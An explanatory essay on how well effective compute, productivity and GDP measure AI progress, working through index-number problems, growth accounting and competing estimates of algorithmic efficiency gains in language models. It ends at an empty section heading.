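# Do productivity, effective compute and GDP measure AI progress?

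## What are these measures, and how can an abstraction leak?

Economists and AI researchers use a few summary quantities to describe the pace and effects of AI. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the training methods. The share of tasks automated is the fraction of human work that machines do instead. Productivity compares what an economy produces with the labour and capital used to produce it, and real gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of that production, adjusted for price changes. Forecasters often link these quantities in several steps to turn an estimate of next year's computing power into a prediction about economic growth.

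These measures can differ widely over the same years. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US output of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in 2024 and again in 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, put real GDP growth at 2.8% in 2024, and its *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) gives 2.1% for 2025. Both sets of figures can be correct because AI is still a small part of the economy, its prices are falling fast, and businesses buy much of it as an input to other products. Neither figure measures the speed of AI progress, because each leaves something out.

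### Leaky abstractions

Programmers call this kind of trouble a leaky abstraction, an idea Joel Spolsky set out in his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). Spolsky uses "abstraction" to mean a simplification of something much more complicated. His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email over the internet. The network below it moves data in small packets and may lose some or deliver them out of order. TCP software checks what has arrived, requests any missing packets again and puts everything back in sequence. A programmer can therefore write an instruction that amounts to "send this message" without thinking about packets.

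On an overloaded network, though, many packets go missing and the message arrives slowly. If someone cuts the cable, it doesn't arrive. A programmer who knows only the simple instruction cannot explain either problem, because the cause lies in the detail that the instruction was meant to hide. Spolsky calls this a leak, and his law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

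Abstractions can be worth using despite the law. Spolsky's complaint was that they save people time working but not time learning what lies beneath. *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, goes further and argues that virtually all good programming abstractions leak, so programmers should ask whether they are better off with a given one than without it. That seems a fair test for economic statistics too. A finance ministry needs a total to plan a budget, because it can't work from a list of every haircut and steel beam sold last year, but it also needs to know when that total will mislead.

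### GDP, prices and quantities

GDP is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Glossary* also defines it as value added, or everything that industry and government produce minus what they use up in producing it. A final good goes to its last buyer, while an intermediate good goes into making something else. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. Similarly, a household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, but a law firm's is an intermediate input that enters GDP only through the legal services the firm sells.

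Nominal GDP measures production at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes. The GDP deflator is a price index equal to nominal GDP divided by real GDP, times 100. In the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, so the deflator rose at an annual rate of about 1.8%.

To build a deflator, statisticians have to compare the prices of goods of the same quality. If a computer costs the same as last year's model but runs twice as fast, computing has become cheaper. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the example of the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index tracks the price of a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 model, which few people in 2018 would have wanted, so shoppers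 did not pay three quarters less for the computers they bought.

In ordinary times, readers of GDP figures can ignore how statisticians combine prices and quantities, because using a different year's prices barely changes the growth rate. Suppose an economy produces $90 of bread and $10 of computing (ten units at $1 each). The next year, bread stays the same, computing output rises by 10%, and the price of computing falls by about 9%, so people still spend $10 on it. Total output has grown by 1.0% at the first year's prices and by 0.9% at the second year's.

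Now suppose computing output rises tenfold in a year while its price falls by 90%. People again spend $10 on computing and $90 on bread, so nominal GDP has not changed. At the old prices, real output has grown by 90%, from $100 to $190. At the new prices, it has grown by about 10%, from $91 to $100. The BEA uses a Fisher index, as Korinek and McKelvey do for their own estimates. The index takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors (the square root of their product) and chains the results for successive periods together. Here the mean gives growth of about 44%. The Fisher index is a sensible compromise, but the abstraction now leaks in Spolsky's sense, because the choice of which prices to use made a difference of a tenth of a percentage point when prices moved slowly and now accounts for most of the answer.

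### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In US nonfarm businesses, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It can rise because technology improves, but also because workers gain skills or firms give each worker more machinery.

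Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to separate out some of these causes. It is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. The BLS sets out the method, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Solow wrote output Q as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A stands for the state of technology. From this it follows that

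TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

where the shares are the fractions of total income that go to workers and to the owners of capital.

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, labour by 1% and capital by 2%, and workers receive 60% of income. Labour growth accounts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points of output growth, and capital growth for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. That leaves 3 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.6, so TFP grew by 1.6%. If all the labour growth is extra hours, labour productivity grew by about 3 − 1 = 2%. TFP growth accounts for 1.6 points of that, and the increase in capital per hour worked accounts for the other 0.4.

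Real figures are similar to those in the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in private nonfarm businesses in 2025, output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. With the same 60% labour share, TFP growth would be just under 0.9%. The BLS used exact shares and unrounded data, and got 0.8%.

Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects more than technology. Better management, economies of scale, and a shift of workers and capital towards more efficient firms also raise it. Income shares are the right weights for the inputs only if markets are perfectly competitive, so that each input earns the value of what it adds to output, and if doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. Real economies meet these conditions only roughly.

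### From computation to GDP

A task is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice or wiring a socket, that a person or a machine can do as part of producing something. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year or algorithm. If a developer uses four times as much computation as before, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute is twelve times as large.

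Many forecasts of the economic effects of AI run along some version of this chain:

computation → effective compute → capability → tasks automated → productivity → GDP

More chips and longer training runs provide more computation, and better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. Models trained with more effective compute do better on capability tests. More capable models can take on more of the tasks that people do, which raises output per worker, and the gains across all industries add up to GDP growth. Each step in this chain relies on an assumption about how one quantity turns into the next.

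The computer scientist Boaz Barak worked through most of the chain in a November 2025 post, *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He starts with a measure of capability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months, and Barak rounds the figure to six. He then assumes that the fraction of tasks in an industry that take people longer than some time T is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling in the length of task that AI can manage then halves the share of tasks it cannot yet do. An industry that is half automated would be about 97% automated after four halvings, or two years.

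For the last step, Barak uses a bound from an economic model of automation. If an industry makes up a fraction x of the economy, automating it completely can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). Automating software, which is about 2% of the economy, could add about 2% to GDP. Automating all cognitive work, which he puts at 30% or more, could add a little over 40%. Faster discovery of new ideas could push the gain higher.

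Barak calls the 1/T assumption "not really justified", and points out that firms may not automate every task that AI could do and that the automated share of tasks has historically grown slowly and steadily. The result is also sensitive to the curve he assumes. If the fraction of long tasks fell with the square root of T instead of with T, the same two years would take the industry from 50% to 87.5%, and one task in eight would still need a person, compared with one in 32 in Barak's version. Forecasters can't determine from METR's data on software tasks which of these curves describes accounting or nursing.

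The history of computing is another reason for caution about the whole chain. Barak estimates that Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, corresponds to growth of about 40% a year. US GDP per person, meanwhile, kept growing at about 2%. One explanation he mentions is that computers became far more productive but people remained the bottleneck.

### Three kinds of failure

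*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post published a few days after Spolsky's essay, objected to the essay's wording. It argued that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, so it cannot fail. Someone has either implemented it badly or picked the wrong abstraction for the job. The distinction is useful for economic measures because a better instrument helps only with bad implementation. These measures can fail in three ways. Bad measurement is a failure of implementation, while the lack of any single quantity to measure and bad extrapolation both come from picking the wrong abstraction.

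The simplest way an abstraction can leak is through bad measurement. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is wrong about a real weight, and a better scale would fix the problem. In the national accounts, government output is measured badly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains that the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates this output mainly from what governments pay their staff, so the figures tend to show little or no productivity growth whatever the staff achieve. A tax office that used AI to process twice as many returns with the same employees would look hardly any more productive. The BLS leaves general government out of its business-sector figures for this reason.

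Sometimes, however, no single well-behaved quantity exists. Whether a marathon runner or a weightlifter is the better athlete depends on how much one values endurance relative to strength, and more accurate measurements won't settle it. The economy of bread and computing has the same problem. Its growth was 10%, 44% or 90% depending on the method, even though every price and quantity was known exactly. One answer holds at every level of income only under special conditions, such as homothetic preferences, where people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Without such conditions, the honest course is to give several numbers, or one number and the weights behind it.

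A measure can be correct and still lead to a bad extrapolation. Spolsky gives the example of driving. Wipers, headlights, a roof and a heater let a driver mostly ignore the weather, but in very heavy rain the tyres may lose their grip and the driver has to slow down. Someone who has timed the trip to work at thirty minutes on a hundred dry days has measured it correctly, but will be late if they allow only thirty minutes in a storm.

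Growth accounting can go wrong in the same way. Suppose competition is imperfect and the correct weight on labour in the earlier example is 50%, although workers receive 60% of income. TFP growth should then be 1.5% instead of 1.6%, a small difference. Now suppose firms install machines so fast that capital grows by 20% in a year, while labour still grows by 1% and output grows by 10%. With a weight of 60% on labour, TFP grows by 1.4%. With the correct weight of 50%, it falls by 0.5%, so the same error in the weight now makes falling productivity appear to rise.

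## What is effective compute, and how is it estimated?

The chain from computation to GDP starts with a multiplication. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, and let A be the efficiency of its algorithms relative to those of a reference year. Effective compute is then

E = A × C

In the earlier example, C rose fourfold and A threefold, so E rose twelvefold. Someone using only the old methods should therefore need twelve times the original computation to match the new model. Nobody runs that experiment at full size, so E depends on a counterfactual, and most disputes about E concern A.

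### The first estimate

Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, set out the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would improve, and the two hoped measurement would ground the argument in evidence. Computing power was fairly easy to count. Algorithmic progress was harder to measure because researchers reported it as gains in accuracy, translation scores or game ratings, and usually ignored the computation required. Even within one measure, gains are hard to compare. A five-point rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown instead held performance constant and counted the computation needed to reach it, so progress in algorithms could be measured in the same unit as progress in hardware.

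"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as its baseline. It measured how much computation it took to train later designs to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and half as much computation per pass. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold gain from hardware.

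The figure depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The figure also varies by task, and the same method showed a 61-fold gain in machine translation in only three years.

Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying two trends. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's level of performance had risen 25-fold by 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. Their method measures efficiency gains only after somebody has reached a level of performance, so it misses the breakthroughs that first made that level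 possible.

### Fitting a curve to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, replaced the single fixed point with a statistical model. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. To this they added the passage of time:

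L = (a / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (b / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow, while a and b set their size and differ between test texts. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the reference year. The rates at which better methods shrink each error over time, even if N and D stay the same, are p and q. The full scaling law also has a constant for loss that no model can remove, but the preferred version omits it because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely.

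By this equation, a model from year Y performs as if it had N × e^((p/α)(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D × e^((q/β)(Y − Y₀)) of data. These are its effective parameters and effective data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute is 6 × effective parameters × effective data. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

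In the actual fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Many people still quote this figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two to six times a year, and growth in physical training computation at about five times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the two trends to get growth in effective compute of more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold when improvements made after pretraining are included.

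Long extrapolations need more caution. From 2014 to 2023, the fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, on top of roughly million-fold growth in physical computation. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

Researchers can also measure the benefit of a single invention in terms of compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the invention. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this measure to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most matched the gain from increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, although fine-tuning typically cost less than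 1% as much as the original training.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most modern language models, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. It lowered the reducible part of the loss by only 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as computation grows, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. Converting loss to computation also magnifies errors. The confidence interval for the fall in loss was 3% to 7%, while the interval for the compute-equivalent gain was 3.3 to 45.7.

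### Higher estimates from benchmarks

Loss on a piece of text says little about whether a model can fix a program or solve an equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured performance with a capability index, a single score inferred from a model's results on many tests. They assumed that

capability = k × log(C) + b

where k is how much the score rises with computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

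That central estimate is based on the slopes of twelve models. The estimate is fourfold a year using k from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1 alone. Allowing for statistical error within each family, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), published in the same month, gave a much higher estimate. It measured how quickly developers reduce the training computation needed to match a capability level that another model has already reached. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training computation than any before, then fitted a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level and 57-fold a year in a weighted average across levels.

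Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The highest figure is partly an accident of timing, because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation. One reader objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The reader accepted that this claim had been wrong but still thought the method overestimated progress. Scher's own expectation is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

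### Why the numbers differ

| Source | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in training computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Index of 10 benchmarks, catch-up only | 16-fold to 57-fold | 2 to 200 |

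Part of the gap arises because some estimates measure progress by loss and others by benchmark scores. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which can raise benchmark scores a great deal without improving the prediction of ordinary text. These models also use more computation for each answer, but the estimates count only training computation, so some of the apparent saving is computation that has moved from training to use. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks.

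Catching up also differs from advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. A regulator who wants to know how soon many others could build today's best model needs the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses legal limits on training computation, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equivalent would take about 10²⁵ in two years at a rate of 3. At a rate of 60, it would take about 3 × 10²², far below a limit set with today's model in mind. Forecasting what the leading developer will achieve next requires the frontier rate instead.

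Progress can be measured by holding either capability or computation fixed. The benchmark study found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of six each year. It also found that capability at fixed computation rose by about 0.3 points a year on the capability index, compared with 0.55 points for frontier models as a whole. Both figures describe the same progress, but the first varies much more between the Llama families because only it requires dividing by the slope k, which is poorly known.

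Anson Ho, the lead author of both language-model papers, raised another problem in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024): the estimate can depend on the direction of comparison. One could measure progress between 2020 and 2024 forwards, as how much more computation the 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance, or backwards, as how much less computation the 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 performance. The results are the same only if the new algorithms reduce computation by the same factor at every scale. If they reduce it by a factor of 10 in large training runs but only 3 in small ones, progress is tenfold measured forwards and threefold measured backwards.

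Hernandez and Brown's figure of 7.5 million mixes the two directions. They defined effective compute forwards, as the compute needed to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods, but one of the factors they multiplied to get the figure, 25, was measured backwards at AlexNet's level of performance. The choice of performance level can greatly affect such estimates. Ho points to an analysis of image recognition in which the time for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold with the accuracy threshold.

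### How good is the evidence?

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho reviewed these estimates and concluded that "the evidence looks pretty shoddy". The main problem is a lack of data. Each model in such a study needs an estimate of its training computation, a measure of its capability and a release date. Developers often keep training computation secret, and benchmarks tend to become too easy within a year or two. With so few data points, coincidences can dominate a trend. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Compounded over twelve months, that difference would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

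The 2024 equation can also misestimate progress because it makes efficiency depend only on the date, as though every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit will attribute some of the gains from those methods to computation, and the estimate of progress will be too low. It will be too high if the best methods belong to laboratories with less computation. Ho reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

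It is also unclear how much of this progress is algorithmic. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown about a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that design differences between the two models could explain so much. Some of the gain may come from algorithms that save more compute at larger scales, but Ho thinks better data also plays an important part. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. The 2024 study could not separate the effect of cleaner text from that of better use of the same text, so its measure of algorithmic efficiency includes both.

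DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This saving of more than thirtyfold doesn't count the computation used to train BERT. Imitation also wouldn't help a developer that already has the best model in the world, because it has nothing better to imitate. A has therefore risen thirtyfold for followers but may not have changed for the leader.

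Ho still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches suggest it. Ho's guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But the agreement between approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates that all fall between about three and four times a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the price of running models after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, so it could be right even if the estimates for training were badly wrong.

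### Effective compute in growth models

Economists who model AI need some input that investment can increase and that determines what AI can do. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, that input is a stock of effective compute. Here E covers all the computing capacity that society uses for AI, for both training models and running them, instead of a single training run. It changes according to

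dE/dt = gE − δE + I × H × S

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ is the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete (about 30% a year), I is investment in new hardware, H is the computation each dollar buys and S is the current level of software efficiency. With a stock of 100 units, software improving at 100% a year and new hardware adding 50 units a year, E grows at a rate of 100 − 30 + 50 = 120 units a year. Better software raises the value of every chip already installed, whereas better hardware helps only through new purchases.

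Part of the stock goes into training. The size of the largest training run, with some allowance for extra computation during use, determines the share of tasks that AI can automate. Below a lower threshold, the share stays at its starting value. Above that threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to the share, until AI can do every task at an upper threshold. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks and the thresholds are a factor of 10,000 apart. A training run 100 times above the lower threshold is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so AI could do 55% of tasks.

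This logarithm makes the forecast less sensitive to A than one might expect. If physical training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute crosses the gap in 3.4 years. With sixfold efficiency growth it takes 2.7 years, and with sixtyfold growth 1.6 years. The distance between the thresholds matters at least as much, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI lets users of GATE choose the distance from a wide range, and acknowledges that the model omits the supply and quality of data and reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

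Other forecasts depend on small differences in the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines effective compute as the supply of AI research labour, which is the computation available for running models multiplied by their efficiency at research tasks. One condition for AI research to keep accelerating without more chips or staff is that this efficiency has grown faster than research effort. Tadepalli's central estimates are that efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year and research staff 2.4 times, so the condition only just holds. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

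## Does one efficiency multiplier hold at every scale?

The formula E = A × C can use a single number for A only if better algorithms cut the computation needed by the same factor for a student with one chip as for a company with a hundred thousand. The factor will change with scale if loss falls faster with computation under the new methods than under the old.

Suppose that loss falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove. With computation C, the new method reaches a loss of C^(−b). The old method needs some larger amount, C′, to get there:

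C′^(−a) = C^(−b), so C′ = C^(b/a)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C′ / C = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is greater than a, this gain grows with C. For example, if b/a = 1.1 and C is measured in units where the two curves meet at 1, the gain rises from about 32 at C = 10¹⁵ to 316 at C = 10²⁵ without any new invention. It doubles with every thousandfold increase in computation. If the exponents are equal and the new method only starts from a lower loss, the gain is the same at every scale and a single A is enough.

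### Adding up the inventions

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' equation implies. They started with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a compressed memory of what came before, whereas a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once.

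They began with ablations, which test how much each component of a model contributes. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the simple operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05.

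The improvements also gave a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying the individual gains from four improvements made since the original transformer gives a total of 3.55x, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Multiplying gains from separate papers risks the same error.

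The full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 6.28-fold at this scale. For inventions they could not easily test, Gundlach and colleagues relied on the literature, allowing a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Together with the 6.28-fold gain, these factors multiply to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

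### From small experiments to the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. The transformer's advantage was 6.28-fold at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 26-fold at a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* places the second comparison at about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would make b/a roughly 1.4. Modern and 2017-style transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate.

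They found one other change whose value depends on scale, by calculation rather than experiment. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using extra computation mostly to enlarge the model rather than to add data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally. The gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule first shrinks with scale and then grows, so even a formula with two exponents doesn't describe it.

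Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 725, the Chinchilla rule gives 3.7, and improvements that don't depend on scale give 2.6. The product is about 6,930, within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000 they set out to explain. The move to transformers accounts for about 74% of this total, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. For the larger runs of 2025, the total is 21,400 and the transformer's share is 68%. Ho and colleagues, using a single multiplier, had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer, although they warned that this would be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to use more computation.

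Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates beyond them by a factor of more than 100,000, and the 2025 estimate by more than a million. Over a factor of 100,000, lowering b/a from 1.4 to 1.3 cuts the gain to about a third, and raising it to 1.5 roughly triples the gain. An error of that size would be as large as the remaining gap between 6,930 and 22,000, so the near match between the two totals is weak evidence that the list of inventions is complete. The abstract of a November 2026 revision of the paper claims to explain only "the majority" of the gains.

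The slope for LSTMs is also uncertain because few people have studied how to scale them, whereas researchers spent years tuning transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9, two thirds of the distance between the two points at which they compared the architectures. Two architectures can also have nearly the same slope. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), the fitted exponents of a new architecture and a mixture-of-experts transformer agreed to three digits, and the gain of 1.13 to 1.29 showed no trend over four scales. Slopes can also change with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the exponents of different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's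 parameters during training, differed modestly at small scale but were nearly identical at large scale.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for a growing transformer advantage at intermediate scale, using translation results from the original transformer paper. One earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 23. Another comparison gave 52. Extrapolating from the small models gives a gain of 91 for 2017, which is too high by this measure but much closer than 6.28.

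### Progress relative to what?

If gains grow with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each using more computation than the last but the same algorithms. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses its whole network for every word, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

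Both growth rates are correct. As in the economy of bread and computing, better measurements would not make them agree, because they measure different things. The LSTM comparison shows how far the field has moved from the methods of the early 2010s. The 63% is irrelevant to a company that already uses transformers and wants to know how much next year's methods will save it.

The finding of zero progress assumes that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale, which may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with computation. If they are right, the series would show progress against a dense transformer too, but still none against a mixture-of-experts model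 from the previous year.

### Which improvements depend on scale?

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent algorithmic advances, which give similar gains at low and high computation, from compute-dependent ones. Compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at low computation, but help a lot at high computation. Based on a literature survey, they class the transformer (a gain of 20 to 50 times) and mixture-of-experts (7 to 11 times) as compute-dependent. They class layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and rotary encoding, which represents the distance between words, as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7 times each.

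They also trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the gain over an unmodified model of the same size, so a figure below 1 means the method used computation less efficiently. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the calculations a transformer uses to compare words. Sparse attention compares only some pairs of words. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip.

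| Method | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification. But neither method gave a gain above 1, and the supposedly constant gains shrank. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The larger model's results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention was given a gain of 0.96 even though its loss of 3.418 was better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the study's own definition, that should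 give a gain of at least 1.

Multi-query attention was a poor choice for testing the idea in any case. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a LessWrong post about the study by its co-author Henry Josephson, pointed out that multi-query attention is meant to make finished models run faster, which the experiments did not measure. In its inventor's tests, it made the decoder, the part that generates text, about 12 times faster and left training speed almost unchanged. The survey is therefore better evidence for scale dependence than the experiments.

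*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests this more directly. It reports that changes such as enlarging a model during training improve the scaling exponent, so their multiplier increases with scale, but that improvements with a constant multiplier are more common. That fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues, in which most inventions give a small, fixed saving and a few come to account for most of the total saving as training runs grow.

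Better data may not give a constant gain either. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a 2025 model, with changes in public training data over the same period. Under what the post calls a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. But a comparison at small scale would underestimate any design change that helps mainly at large scale. Forethought also cites a paper that found filtering data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

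### Efficiency as a function of computation

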